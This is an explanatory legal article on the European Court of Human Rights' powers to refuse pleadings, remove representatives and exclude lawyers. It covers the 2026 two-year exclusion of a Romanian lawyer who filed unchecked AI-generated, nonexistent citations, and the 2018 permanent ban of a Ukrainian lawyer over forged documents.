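# The European Court of Human Rights' power to exclude lawyers, and its use in the 2026 Romanian AI-citation case

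## How are people represented before the European Court of Human Rights?

On 13 November 2026 the President of the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing or assisting anyone before the Court for two years. The lawyer had used artificial-intelligence (AI) tools to draft her written arguments in a pending case, had not properly checked the result, and had cited judgments that do not exist. The Court announced the decision five days later in a press release, *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026).

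The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a State has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty. The member States of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union, set up the Court in 1959. The Council now has 46 member States, with about 700 million inhabitants in total, according to the Court's *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). States can bring cases against one another, but cases usually come from a person, a non-governmental organisation or a group of individuals. Whoever brings the case is the applicant, and the State it is brought against is the respondent.

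Applicants must first take their complaint through their national courts, usually up to the highest one, and then apply to the European Court of Human Rights within four months. The Court is not a further court of appeal. In *The European Court of Human Rights Questions & Answers for Lawyers* (2023), the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) urges lawyers to tell clients "clearly and repeatedly" that the Court does not decide questions of national law.

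### The judges and the Registry

The European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) provide for four sizes of bench. A single judge can reject a plainly inadmissible application. A Committee of three judges can do the same, and can also give judgment where the Court's case-law already settles the point. A Chamber of seven hears cases that need fuller argument, and a Grand Chamber of seventeen hears a small number of the most important cases.

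Every judge belongs to one of the Court's Sections, of which there must be at least four, and each Chamber is drawn from a Section. The Chamber includes the President of the Section and the judge elected in respect of the respondent State, and its other members serve by rotation. The President of the Section normally presides as President of the Chamber, but no judge may preside in a case against his or her own country. The President of the Chamber handles much of the daily running of a case, and sets the deadlines, decides whether a late document goes into the file and can approve a representative who is not a lawyer.

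The President of the Court is a different office. The full body of judges elects one of its members to the post for three years, and Mattias Guyomar has held it since 30 May 2025, according to the Court's *Presidency of the Court* page. The President directs the Court's administration, presides over the Grand Chamber and issues practice directions, which are detailed instructions on matters such as how to file documents. He takes no part in Chamber cases unless they concern the State for which he was elected. The President of the Court decided to exclude the Romanian lawyer, on a proposal from the Chamber that had her case.

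The Registry, the Court's permanent staff under an elected Registrar, supports the judges, keeps the archives and handles all correspondence to and from the Court. In a public question session in March 2026, Guyomar said the Registry had more than 700 staff, according to a machine transcript, Sozai's *Q&A with President Guyomar and Registrar Tsirli*. He also said that in single-judge cases, the staff prepare the file and propose an outcome, and the judge decides whether to follow the proposal.

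### From application form to observations

An applicant starts a case in writing, by filling in the Court's form with a concise statement of the facts, the alleged violations and the steps already taken in the national courts. The applicant may attach up to 20 further pages, but the form must contain enough for the Court to understand the case without reading anything else. The Registry enforces the requirements for the form strictly. In 2025 the Court disposed of 8,300 files administratively, without any judge ruling on them, and 93% of those had failed to meet the requirements.

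An application that passes this check goes to a Section. Single judges decide most of these applications, and decided 27,488 in 2025. If a case seems to deserve fuller examination, a member of the Court called the judge rapporteur studies the file first and can ask the parties for documents.

The turning point is communication, when the Chamber or the President of the Section sends the application to the respondent State and invites it to reply in writing. The applicant then responds. These written arguments are called observations, and the Romanian lawyer's errors were in one of them. The Court communicated 11,587 applications in 2025.

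Under the practice direction on written pleadings, a party filing observations comments on the facts only where it disputes or wants to add to them, then argues admissibility, then the merits. If the Court has asked specific questions, the party should limit its legal arguments to them. The headings should follow the style of the Court's own judgments, and a pleading of more than thirty pages needs a summary. Until the application is communicated, an applicant may write in the official language of any State party to the Convention, including Romanian. After that, everything must be in English or French unless the President of the Chamber allows the continued use of a national language.

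The Chamber usually considers admissibility and merits together, on the papers. It can hold a hearing if it thinks it needs one.

### When an applicant needs a representative, and who can be one

Under Rule 36 § 1 of the Rules of Court, applicants may initially present their own case or use a representative, who may be an advocate or another person. An applicant and their representative must both sign the authority section of the application form.

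Once an application has been communicated to the respondent government, the applicant "should be represented" under Rule 36 § 2, unless the President of the Chamber decides otherwise. At a hearing, the applicant "must" be represented under Rule 36 § 3, unless the President "exceptionally" allows otherwise, if necessary on condition that an advocate or other approved representative assists the applicant. The requirement is therefore somewhat weaker during the written stage, and most cases don't go beyond that stage.

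Rule 36 § 4 (a) governs who may represent an applicant after communication. Any advocate may do so if they are licensed to practise in a State party to the Convention and live in a State party, which need not be the same one. For example, a lawyer from the Iași bar can act in a case against Portugal. The rule also allows "any other person approved by the President of the Chamber", such as an academic or an adviser from a campaigning organisation. An applicant who wins can recover the fees of someone who is not an advocate only if that person obtained approval beforehand. All representatives need an adequate understanding of English or French.

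Some people face limits on acting as representatives because they used to work at the Court. Former judges may never act in a case that was already before the Court when they left, and must wait two years before acting in a newer one. The Court's *Revised Practice Direction on the Institution of proceedings* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, clarifies when former Registry staff may represent applicants.

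Some in the legal profession are uneasy about how open the second route is. Early in 2026 the Court, which writes its own Rules, consulted the bars on an amendment for children, people with restricted legal capacity and others in a comparably vulnerable position. It would let the President of the Section ask a government to have a court, another national authority or a bar association appoint an independent representative for them. The CCBE (2026) welcomed the aim but worried that the State being sued might influence the choice of the applicant's representative. It also objected that the words "any other person" could let people with little training in Strasbourg litigation represent these applicants, and asked that the appointee be, in principle, a lawyer registered with a bar.

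### National bars license, the Court admits

The Court has no bar of its own. Lawyers qualify to appear before it by qualifying in their home country, where the national bar that licensed them and the national disciplinary bodies have the power to suspend or revoke their licence. The Court controls only who may appear before it.

The Court and the national bar can both act on the same conduct, but a decision by one does not settle the matter for the other. A lawyer whom the Court excludes can still practise in national courts unless the national bar also acts. A lawyer who loses a national licence, and holds none in another State party, needs the approval of the President of the Chamber to represent someone before the Court. Before excluding a lawyer, the Court must invite comments from the lawyer's bar, because the bar has its own interest in the matter.

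National bodies have been dealing with AI-generated citations themselves. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) reported that the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal had struck off a lawyer who filed false citations while defending himself before it. He was there because of a criminal conviction, so the case gives little indication of the penalty for the citations alone. In a case described by IRPA, a constitutional court fined a lawyer whose complaint relied on 12 decisions attributed to either that court or Strasbourg, a substantial portion of which did not exist. That court had imposed only four fines in its history.

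### Why the Court depends on accurate pleadings

Under Rule 44A, the parties must "cooperate fully in the conduct of the proceedings" and take any action within their power that the Court considers necessary for the proper administration of justice. The Rules define the parties as the applicant and the respondent State, so read literally, this duty does not bind a representative. In practice, the representative carries it out for the applicant, and a letter from the Court to the advocate counts as a letter to the client.

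The Court's caseload is a practical reason for insisting on cooperation. On 31 October 2026 it had 59,800 applications pending, up 12% since the start of the year, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics* (2026). Committees had 46,600 of these, Chambers or the Grand Chamber had 7,300, and single judges had 5,900. The Court has one judge's seat for each of the 46 States, so there were about 1,300 pending applications per seat.

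Most legal argument before the Court relies on its earlier judgments. The CCBE guide notes that the Court usually considers itself bound by its previous interpretations of the Convention, and advises lawyers who invoke its case-law in national courts to cite the specific paragraphs they rely on. A precise reference saves the reader time if the paragraph exists and supports the point. If it doesn't, someone at the Court has to discover the error, which can easily take longer than writing the citation did. Síofra O'Leary, then President of the Court, wrote in her foreword to the guide that lawyers who plead properly help the Court spend its resources well and continue to produce good judgments despite its large docket.

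### Hallucinated citations

A hallucinated citation is an AI-generated reference to a judgment or passage that does not exist. Language models generate text by predicting likely words or fragments of words, one after another, from patterns in their training material. Legal citations follow a highly regular pattern. For example, the real citation *Idalov v. Russia*, no. 5826/03, consists of a surname, a State, a serial number and two digits for the year of the application. A model trained on thousands of citations can produce a new one in the same format, at a point in an argument where a lawyer would put a citation. This process does not include checking the citation against a list of real cases.

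Some tools search a legal database first and write from what they find. This should reduce outright invention, but the tool can still misdescribe a genuine judgment or cite it for a proposition it doesn't support. Such errors are not hallucinated citations in the strict sense, and they are harder to catch. A reader can usually detect an invented case by searching for it in HUDOC, the Court's free public database of its case-law. The reader has to open a real judgment to discover that a paragraph attributed to it is invented, and has to understand a real paragraph to see that it is irrelevant.

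A false citation does not by itself prove that anyone used AI, since people can misremember cases or make them up. The Ukrainian Judiciary's *Submission of procedural documents citing non-existent Supreme Court resolutions and legal positions* (2026) summarises a ruling in which Ukraine's Supreme Court said that references to non-existent rulings "may indicate" AI hallucinations. The Supreme Court still treated such references as a bad-faith use of procedural rights, and held that parties who use AI must keep it under professional human oversight. In the Romanian case, the lawyer acknowledged using AI, so the European Court did not need to infer it.

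Lawyers can check case law for free, though it takes time. Besides HUDOC, the Court runs an online research platform with the same material that its judges and staff use. The Registrar, Marialena Tsirli, said in the session transcribed by Sozai that the Court opened the platform to the public in 2022 and released Ukrainian, Turkish and Romanian versions in early 2025.

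## What do the Court's rules allow it to do to a representative?

If a representative causes trouble, the President of the Chamber can refuse to accept what they have filed or order their removal from the case under Rule 36 § 4 (b) and (c). The President of the Court can also exclude them from every case under Rule 44D.

The wording below comes from the European Court of Human Rights' Rules of Court, in the edition that took effect on 15 September 2025. The Court last amended both rules on 7 February 2022 and was still publishing the September 2025 edition in August 2026. That edition very probably still applied when the President excluded the Romanian lawyer on 13 November 2026, since the Court's press release about her refers to the same paragraph numbers and the same test.

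| | Refusing submissions: Rule 36 § 4 (b) | Removal: Rule 36 § 4 (c) | Exclusion: Rule 44D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | President of the Chamber | President of the Chamber | President of the Court, on a Chamber's reasoned proposal |
| Test | Submissions that are "abusive, frivolous, vexatious, misleading or prolix" | Exceptional circumstances, and circumstances or conduct that warrant removal | Exceptional circumstances, and conduct that warrants exclusion |
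| Who must have a chance to comment | Nobody | The representative | The representative, and any government and bar association concerned |
| Scope | All or part of the submissions | One case | Every case before the Court |
| Duration | Does not apply | The rest of the case | A definite or indefinite period |

### Refusing submissions

The five adjectives in Rule 36 § 4 (b) cover a wide range of bad pleading. Frivolous submissions contain no serious argument, vexatious ones harass the other side or the Court, and prolix ones are far too long. The representative need not have meant any harm. The rule does not limit "misleading" to deliberate deception, so a false citation could fall under it even if the lawyer believed it was real.

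The President of the Chamber can refuse submissions without exceptional circumstances and without hearing anyone first. The President can also "make any other order" that seems appropriate, most obviously an order for the representative to file a shorter or corrected version. It is doubtful whether this power includes fines, because neither Rule 36 nor Rule 44D mentions them.

Refusing submissions can hurt the applicant, who may lose good arguments along with bad ones, but it does not end the application. The Court has a separate power, under Article 35 § 3 (a) of the Convention, to declare a whole application inadmissible as an abuse of the right of application, for example because it was knowingly based on false facts. Rule 36 § 4 (b) does not affect that power.

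The provision also applies to both sides, although it is in a rule on the representation of applicants. It covers the representative of "a party", which can be a State, so the Court can also refuse a government's long-winded or misleading observations. However, only someone acting for an applicant can be removed. Governments are represented by Agents they appoint under Rule 35, and the President of the Chamber cannot remove an Agent under Rule 36 § 4 (c).

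Some bad pleadings are excluded before this rule applies. Under Rule 38 § 1, observations that arrive late or breach a practice direction are left out of the case file unless the President of the Chamber decides otherwise. A forty-page pleading without a summary could be excluded just for breaching a practice direction, even if it was polite and accurate.

Suppose a lawyer acts for a family whose land the State has confiscated. He files twenty pages of observations, and in eight of them he calls the national judges thieves and the government's Agent a liar. The President of the Chamber can refuse those eight pages and keep the twelve about the land. The lawyer stays on the case, and the family keeps the arguments it needs.

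### Removal from one case

Under Rule 36 § 4 (c), the President of the Chamber can bar a representative from continuing to "represent or assist" the applicant in that case, and tell the applicant to find someone else. The word "assist" matters because applicants are sometimes allowed to present their own case with a lawyer's help, and a lawyer barred from representing them can't provide that help either.

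The President can remove a representative only in exceptional circumstances, and must also consider that "the circumstances or the conduct" of the representative warrant it. A representative can therefore be removed without having done anything wrong. Suppose two brothers apply together through one lawyer, then fall out over which of them owned the house. The lawyer can no longer serve both of them, and the wording of the rule would allow the President to remove the lawyer for that reason. By contrast, an exclusion under Rule 44D has to rest on the representative's conduct.

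Before ordering removal, the President must let the representative comment. The rule gives no one else that right, including the applicant, who may want to keep the lawyer, but the President is free to ask the applicant anyway. The rule also does not require the President to give reasons.

In the invented case, the lawyer files the eight pages again and adds a letter accusing the judge rapporteur of taking bribes. The President invites him to comment, receives another page of insults, and removes him from the case. The family has to find a new lawyer, who will need time to learn the file. The removed lawyer can continue to act in his nineteen other cases before the Court.

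### Exclusion from the Court

Rule 44D § 1 opens with "exceptional circumstances", a phrase also used in the rule on removal. The judges who wrote the Rules did not define it in either place. Rule 39, on interim measures, also requires exceptional circumstances, but it specifies that it is for cases with an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a Convention right. The Court has had to establish what "exceptional" means for exclusion through its decisions.

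The President of the Court must also consider that the person's conduct "so warrants", meaning that it justifies exclusion in particular. Conduct can be bad enough for refusal or removal without justifying exclusion. The rule therefore sets one test for the circumstances and another for the conduct, but in practice the two can merge. In the Romanian case, according to the European Court of Human Rights, the Chamber concluded that the lawyer's conduct itself met the "exceptional circumstances" threshold. It did not look for anything exceptional outside her conduct, such as a crisis in the proceedings.

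The rule is not entirely clear about whose conduct can lead to exclusion. The English text refers to "the advocate, or [...] the person appointed under Rule 36 § 4 (a)", the provision on who may act for an applicant after communication. Because of the comma, "the advocate" could mean any advocate, including one who assists a government. The French text, in the European Court of Human Rights' *Règlement de la Cour* (2025), uses a plural participle, *désignés* ("appointed"), which applies to both the advocate and the other person. On that wording, only people who act for applicants can be excluded.

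It is also unclear whether the Court can remove or exclude people who send in application forms but never have a case communicated. Rule 36 § 4 (a) deals with representation after communication, so they could argue that the Court never "appointed" them under it and has no such power over them. But the President of the Chamber can order removal "at any stage of the proceedings", which suggests that the power also applies before communication. The Romanian lawyer could not argue that she was never appointed, because she had filed observations in a communicated case.

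#### The Chamber's proposal

The President of the Court cannot start the process alone, because Rule 44D § 2 requires a reasoned proposal from a Chamber. The conduct is therefore assessed first by judges who are likely to have seen it themselves, and the final decision is made by a judge who usually has not. But if the case is against the State for which the President was elected, the President could sit in the Chamber that makes the proposal and then decide whether to accept it. Rule 44D has no provision for that overlap.

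The proposal must come from a Chamber, but most of the Court's pending applications are before Committees. A Committee that comes across a badly behaved lawyer presumably has to pass the matter to a Chamber.

The French text requires the Chamber to make a proposal, but it applies the word "reasoned" only to the President's decision. The difference had no effect in the Romanian case, where the Chamber gave reasons for its proposal and the President approved the two years it had asked for. Since the President "may" use the power, a President could also reject a proposal. It is an open question whether a President could impose a longer exclusion than the Chamber proposed, since the lawyer would not have commented on the longer period.

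#### Who can comment

The person facing exclusion, "any Government concerned" and "any Bar Association concerned" must have the chance to comment before the decision. An invitation is enough; in the Romanian case, the exclusion went ahead although the Iași Bar Association did not respond to its invitation. The rule gives no right to an oral hearing or to reply to the others' comments, but the Chamber in that case circulated the comments and invited replies.

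The Rules do not define a "concerned" government. If a lawyer from the Iași bar misbehaved in a case against Portugal, the term would most naturally cover Portugal, as the respondent, and perhaps Romania, where the lawyer is licensed. The respondent usually has something useful to contribute, because it has had to answer the pleadings in question. But inviting it to comment is a little awkward, because it also benefits if a persistent opponent is excluded from its cases. The bar's right to comment partly offsets this, provided the bar replies.

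Rule 44D gives an excluded lawyer's clients no right to comment, even though they have a lot to lose, and it does not require the Court to tell them the result. In the Romanian case, the Court informed the applicants anyway.

#### The decision and its reach

The President's decision must contain reasons, and the Court must inform the person, the government and the bar of it. From then on the person may no longer represent or assist "a party before the Court". A "party" can be a State as well as an applicant, so an excluded lawyer can't represent or assist a government before it either. The Rules define "the Court" to include every formation from a single judge to the Grand Chamber.

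An exclusion also applies to cases the lawyer has already begun. The English press release on the Romanian case did not say this explicitly, but the French version, the European Court of Human Rights' *Une avocate roumaine interdite pendant deux ans de représenter des requérants* (2026), stated that the order covered both pending and future applications. A lawyer with a large Strasbourg practice could therefore lose dozens of clients in a day. When a President of a Chamber removes a representative, the President also directs the applicant to seek another. Rule 44D has no equivalent for the clients of an excluded lawyer, and the Chambers dealing with their cases have to decide how to proceed.

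The exclusion applies only to the lawyer concerned. If an applicant has two representatives, as the applicants in the Romanian case did, the other can continue. The application also continues, and whatever the excluded lawyer filed stays in the file unless the President of the Chamber refuses it under Rule 36 § 4 (b). The two powers can be used together, with one judge refusing the defective observations and another excluding the lawyer who wrote them.

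An exclusion may last for a "definite or indefinite period". An indefinite exclusion has no end date, so the person stays out until a President decides to let them back in.

The lawyer in the invented case turns out to have filed the same eight pages of insults in all twenty of his cases. Removal now works poorly, because the Presidents of the various Chambers would have to make twenty orders, each with its own invitation to comment, and the lawyer could still file new cases. One Chamber instead drafts a proposal to exclude him for three years, invites comments from him, his bar and the governments he has been insulting, and sends the proposal to the President of the Court. If the President accepts it, a single order covers the twenty cases and any new ones.

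The number of cases makes exclusion more useful in this example, but the rule sets no minimum. The Court excluded the Romanian lawyer over one set of observations in one case. The Court also does not have to try the lighter measures first, and could exclude a lawyer who had never received a warning if it considered the conduct serious enough.

Exclusion takes longer than removal because it requires seven judges, then an eighth, and usually several sets of comments, instead of one judge and one set. Rule 44D gives the President no power to suspend the lawyer in the meantime, so the hypothetical lawyer can keep filing insults in his other nineteen cases unless the Presidents of those Chambers remove him case by case.

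### What Rule 44D leaves out

Rule 44D, on exclusion, does not list offences. It refers only to "conduct", whereas Rule 36 § 4 (b), on the mildest of the powers, uses five adjectives. "Conduct" covers lying to the Court, insulting it, forging a client's signature and failing to check a citation. The rule does not require intent, so carelessness can be enough. It also sets no standard of proof and no time limit after which old misconduct stops counting.

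A Chamber that wants to exclude someone therefore has to find a standard of behaviour elsewhere. The Chamber in the Romanian case found it in Romania's Legal Profession Act, the rules of the Romanian profession and the Court's own case-law. This approach suits lawyers, who already know, or should know, the rules of their own bar. It works less well for a representative who isn't a lawyer and so has no bar, such as an academic whom the President of the Chamber has approved.

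The rule also sets no minimum or maximum length for an exclusion, and no scale matching periods to types of misconduct. An exclusion of one month or of thirty years would comply with it. It doesn't list factors that should make the period longer or shorter, such as an apology, a previous warning or harm to the client. A lawyer can predict the likely length only from the Court's earlier exclusions.

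Leaving the grounds and length of exclusion open helps the Court deal with new kinds of misconduct. The Court last amended Rule 44D in February 2022, more than nine months before the public release of ChatGPT, and it could still use the rule on hallucinated citations without amending it. A list of offences drawn up at that time would probably not have included them. But representatives have little warning of what might lead to exclusion and for how long. The duty to give reasons helps only if other representatives can read the reasons.

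The rule does not require the Court to publish exclusion decisions. The Court must inform the person, the government and the bar, but they may all keep the decision private. In November 2026 the Court chose to issue a press release, a summary by the Registry that does not bind the Court. It is hard to be sure how often the Court has used the power, because it may have excluded other lawyers without publishing the decisions.

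### Why restoration is not an appeal

Rule 44D provides no appeal, and the usual ways to challenge a result in Strasbourg don't cover an exclusion order. Rule 73 allows "a party" to ask for a case to go to the Grand Chamber, and Rule 80 allows a party to ask the Court to revise a judgment. An excluded representative isn't a party, and an exclusion order isn't a judgment in the case. There is also no higher court to hear a complaint about the order.

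An excluded person can instead ask for restoration under Rule 44D § 3 by sending a request, with reasons, to the President of the Court, the office that ordered the exclusion. The President consults any government and bar association concerned and, "as appropriate", the Chamber that proposed the exclusion. The President may then restore the person's rights of representation and, if so, must inform the person, the government and the bar.

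Unlike an appeal, a request for restoration goes back to the President who made the original decision, or to a successor if the presidency has changed hands. If the request succeeds, the person regains their rights from that point on, but the original decision stands and there is no finding that it was wrong. An excluded lawyer can use the request to argue that the President got the facts wrong, but the rule does not require the President to address that argument. The exclusion stays in force while the President considers the request.

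The rule leaves the conditions for restoring a lawyer as open as those for excluding one. It sets no test for restoration and no limit on the number of requests. It also has no waiting period, so a lawyer could apply the week after the order. The President has no express duty to give reasons for a refusal.

Suppose the hypothetical lawyer, excluded for three years, waits one year, then withdraws the accusation of bribery, apologises to the judges and the Agent, and asks to be restored. His bar supports the request, but one of the governments does not. The President can let him back in early or leave the three-year exclusion in place. If he never asks, the exclusion presumably ends after three years, since the President's order goes no further. If the exclusion were indefinite, the rule would provide no way back except a request under § 3.

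## Why did the Court permanently ban a lawyer in 2018, and how did the rules change in 2022?

On 4 December 2018, the Court permanently barred the Ukrainian lawyer Nataliya Tselovalnichenko from representing or assisting applicants in pending and future cases. At the time, the Rules allowed the President of a Chamber to remove a representative from a case, but no rule expressly allowed the Court to exclude someone from every case. The Court added that power to Rule 44D on 7 February 2022.

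The Court announced the ban on Tselovalnichenko, a Ukrainian lawyer, in a press release on 12 December 2018. It attributed the ban to her "fraudulent and abusive behaviour". It said that she had submitted documents with "obvious signs of forgery" in a number of applications, and that in several others she had applied on behalf of people who had died, without telling the Court that they were dead. The press release did not identify any of these applications, and the Court did not publish the decision. More detail emerged about a year later, when the Court ruled on six applications that she had lodged.

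### The suspicious letters

The six applications concerned judgments that Ukrainian courts had given against State bodies between 2009 and 2011, several of them over pensions. The complaint in each was that the State had still not paid. Each complaint depended on evidence that the judgment remained unenforced when the application reached the Court, and Tselovalnichenko supplied letters from local offices to confirm this.

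Five of these letters appear in *Chepelenko and Others v. Ukraine* (2020), a Committee decision of the European Court of Human Rights. All five came from offices that seemed to have closed, moved or changed their names before the date on the letter. One, dated November 2017, came from a social security department in the eastern city of Luhansk that had closed in January 2014, according to the State register. Another, dated July 2017, came from a Luhansk bailiffs' office that had closed in 2006. The judges reasoned that even if the two bodies had re-registered under new numbers, they would have had to leave Luhansk, because the Ukrainian government had lost control of the city in 2014 and had ordered public bodies to relocate.

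The evidence was stronger for some letters than for others. Two pension offices in the Kyiv region had apparently taken more than three years to answer requests from 2013, and had answered under names they no longer used. Leftover headed paper could explain the old name on one of these letters, since that office had changed its name only a week before the letter's date, but it could not explain a letter from an office that had closed eleven years earlier.

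The clearest case is the Court's *Beskryla v. Ukraine* (2019). On 1 February 2017 Tselovalnichenko lodged an application for a woman who had died on 24 July 2015. The applicant's box on the form contained a signature dated 1 February 2017. The file also contained a pension office letter from January 2017 stating that the woman was still receiving a disability pension. When the Court asked for the original of that letter, Tselovalnichenko replied, 21 months after the woman's death, that the applicant had lost interest in the case.

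The judges concluded that the authority form was "necessarily forged", though they did not say by whom. They had learned of the woman's death only in April 2019, four months after the ban, from her son. The Court must therefore have been referring to other cases when it announced in 2018 that Tselovalnichenko had filed applications on behalf of dead people.

### The warning and her reply

The Court had been asking Tselovalnichenko for originals since the spring of 2017. In one case she obtained more time but never answered, and in another she said the client had lost interest. In two others she replied that the Court already had the originals, but the judges in *Chepelenko* thought the documents were obviously copies.

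On 20 February 2018 the Court wrote to her again to repeat its request, invite her to comment on whether the letters were authentic and warn her that it could bar a lawyer under Rule 36 § 4 (b). In a reply that arrived on 21 March, she wrote that her practice was not to meet clients in person, and that they sent her documents by post, which she forwarded to the Court. She said that she could not verify what her clients told her, and that it was for the Court and the Ukrainian State to check whether the judgments had been enforced.

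If this account was true, Tselovalnichenko may have been careless without being dishonest, since a client or somebody else could have forged the letters. But Luhansk had had no Ukrainian postal service since July 2014, so clients there would have needed to send their papers from somewhere else. The account also doesn't explain how she came to report that a dead woman had lost interest.

The Court banned her about eight months after receiving the reply. It did not determine who produced the documents in either of its later decisions. In *Chepelenko* the judges expressed only "serious doubt" about whether the letters were authentic, which is weaker than the "obvious signs of forgery" in the press release. But the ban also rested on cases beyond those six, where the evidence may have been stronger.

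### What happened to her clients

The Court wrote to Tselovalnichenko's clients at their last known home addresses to tell them about the ban. It also asked the media to report the decision, because some clients lived in areas that the post did not reach.

The Court asked the lawyer's clients to appoint a new representative if it had already communicated their application to the Ukrainian government. The other clients could appoint one at any time, or wait until they needed one. The Court also asked the Ukrainian government to inform the national bar association of the ban and the reasons for it.

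The Court did not rule on whether Ukraine had violated the Convention in any of the six applications covered by the two published decisions. Three applicants had given addresses in Luhansk but no telephone number or email address, so the Court could not contact them. Two others received letters from the Court in spring 2019 and did not answer. In January 2020 the Court struck these five cases out of its list, although it can restore a case if the circumstances justify it.

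The sixth application was the dead woman's. Her son, who had inherited the right to the unpaid money, asked to continue the case, but the Court declared it inadmissible as an abuse of the right of application.

In *Chepelenko* the judges described the conduct of a case as essentially a matter between applicants and their lawyer, so they considered Tselovalnichenko responsible for telling her clients about the ban. This reasoning is uncomfortable because it made the clients depend on someone the Court had just barred for fraudulent behaviour. The press release was a more realistic way to reach them, but it is impossible to know whether anyone in Luhansk saw it.

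### Did the old rules allow a permanent ban?

In 2018, the rule on removing a representative was Rule 36 § 4 (b), now Rule 36 § 4 (c). In exceptional circumstances, the President of the Chamber could direct that a representative "may no longer represent or assist the applicant" and that the applicant should find another. The Court had last amended the rule in 2003, and the text was unchanged in the 2021 edition of the Rules of Court.

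Leyla-Denisa Obreja, a human rights scholar and lawyer, argued in *ECtHR Orders Permanent Ban* (2019) that this wording covered only one set of proceedings. The rule gave the power to the President of a Chamber, who presides over particular cases, and referred to "the applicant" in the singular. No rule mentioned a permanent ban. She concluded that the ban was probably beyond the Court's powers (*ultra vires*).

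Obreja then considered whether the old Rule 44D could have supported the ban instead. The Court introduced that rule in 2004, and it covered the same five kinds of bad submissions as today's Rule 36 § 4 (b), including misleading ones. If a representative made any, the President of the Chamber could "exclude that representative from the proceedings", refuse the submissions or "make any other order" that seemed appropriate. Forged letters are plainly misleading, and "any other order" is very broad. Obreja accepted that a broad interpretation could justify the ban, but she thought that even these measures applied only within a single set of proceedings.

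The text of the old Rule 44D supports her on this, because it limited exclusion to "the proceedings". If "any other order" also included exclusion from every case, that limit would have had no purpose. The order also had to come from the President of a Chamber, who had no obvious authority over cases before other Chambers. The Court also did not rely on the old Rule 44D, but cited Rule 36 § 4 (b) in the press release and both later decisions.

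Obreja also mentioned Rule 44B, under which the President of the Chamber may take "any steps" if a party fails to comply with an order about the conduct of the proceedings. Tselovalnichenko had failed to produce originals the Court had requested. But a representative is not a party, so this rule is an even weaker basis for sanctioning a lawyer.

The ban is easier to defend for pending cases. The Presidents of the Chambers could have removed Tselovalnichenko from each of those cases separately, so a single decision arguably just saved paperwork. The six published applications were all before the same Section, and if most of the others were too, one judge might have been able to sign nearly all the orders. This argument doesn't work for future cases, which did not yet have an applicant for her to stop representing or a Chamber to make the order.

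The Court could also have claimed an inherent power to protect itself from fraud, regardless of its Rules. It is hard to believe that a court must accept new applications from a lawyer who keeps filing forged papers just because no rule lets it refuse them. But the Court did not make this argument in the press release or the two decisions. The practice of other international courts, as Obreja described it, gives this argument limited support. The Court of Justice of the European Union can exclude a lawyer by reasoned order after hearing the person, but only "from the proceedings". The International Criminal Court has a full disciplinary code for lawyers, with a right to respond and a time limit for complaints. The procedural rules of the International Court of Justice don't provide for exclusion.

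On the published texts, then, Obreja was probably right that the Court lacked an express power to ban anyone from future cases.

### Was the procedure fair?

Obreja's other objections concerned fairness. The Court had published neither its reasoning nor the name of the judge or Chamber responsible. She found it unclear whether Tselovalnichenko had been able to defend herself, and inferred from the press release that the Court had not respected the usual safeguards. She cited recommendations adopted in 2000 by the Council of Europe, the Court's parent organisation, under which lawyers facing discipline should be able to take part in the proceedings and seek judicial review of the result.

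Tselovalnichenko made similar complaints to a Ukrainian newspaper. According to Pravdoshukach's *European Court of Human Rights* (2019), she said that nobody had told her the details of the alleged misconduct and that she could neither defend herself nor appeal. She suggested that the ban might be revenge for her support of mass applications over the war in eastern Ukraine. The newspaper reported that nearly 200 of her clients had pending cases. It was not a neutral source, as it devoted the whole issue to alleged corruption at the Court, but it obtained a reply from the Court's press unit. The unit called the ban "an internal decision of a procedural nature" and said that the Court does not normally publish such decisions.

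*Chepelenko*, which the Court decided after Obreja had written, partly answers the complaint that nobody heard Tselovalnichenko. She knew which letters the Court doubted and that a ban was possible, and she replied in writing. She was therefore wrong to say that she could not defend herself, at least about those letters. But the February 2018 warning covered documents in only four of the applications in that decision, and the ban also rested on other cases. The judges did not record whether anyone had asked her about the dead applicants, or had warned her that a ban could be permanent and cover every case.

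The two later decisions also give some of the missing reasons, though the first came eleven months after the ban. In them, the Court explained why particular applications failed, but not why it chose a permanent ban over a shorter one or how it interpreted Rule 36 § 4 (b) to permit either.

Two days after the press release, the Bar Council of Ukraine accused the Court of applying a "presumption of guilt" to a lawyer and announced that it would take the matter to the CCBE (Ukrainian National Bar Association, *BCU will appeal to the CCBE*, 2018). The Council feared that Ukrainian courts, which by law treat Strasbourg case-law as a source of law, might use the decision to exclude other lawyers from their proceedings. It had not seen the decision and made its protest conditional on the press release being accurate.

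The fear about national courts seems exaggerated, because an order about one lawyer's conduct sets no general rule for national judges to apply. The phrase "presumption of guilt" is also inexact, since the Convention's presumption of innocence protects people charged with a criminal offence, and the ban was a procedural measure. Still, the Court publicly called a named lawyer fraudulent, which comes close to accusing her of a crime, and it did not say what standard of proof it applied.

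Obreja also doubted whether the Court could declare documents forged without an investigation by the Ukrainian authorities. She thought the press release might have harmed Tselovalnichenko's right to reputation, although she considered it too early to claim a violation. The judges could use a public register and a death certificate to establish that an office had closed or that an applicant had died, without a criminal investigation, but they would have needed much more to establish who had forged a signature.

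There is a reasonable explanation for naming Tselovalnichenko publicly. The Court said it wanted to avoid harming her clients, and it could not warn people in Luhansk about their lawyer without naming her. Obreja also asked why the Court had not just excluded the forged evidence and let her continue. Excluding evidence might have been enough for one doubtful letter, but it would not have helped with applications on behalf of dead people, where there was no client to protect, and the Court would still have had to check every document she filed afterwards.

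### What the 2022 amendments changed

Obreja had recommended that the Court codify its rules on temporary and permanent bans, and the Court did so in February 2022. The CCBE's *Position Papers* page lists a position on amending Rules 36 and 44 dated 7 April 2020, so an amendment was under discussion within sixteen months of the ban. The change may have been a reaction to the Tselovalnichenko case, but the timing does not show that, or that criticism from Obreja or the bar led to it.

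The amendments moved the existing powers elsewhere and gave Rule 44D a new purpose. Its heading changed from "Inappropriate submissions by a party" to one about exclusion from representing or assisting before the Court.

| Power | Before 7 February 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing submissions | Rule 44D | Rule 36 § 4 (b) |
| Removal from one case | Rule 36 § 4 (b), or Rule 44D for improper submissions | Rule 36 § 4 (c) |
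| Exclusion from every case | No express rule | Rule 44D §§ 1 and 2 |
| Restoration | No express rule | Rule 44D § 3 |

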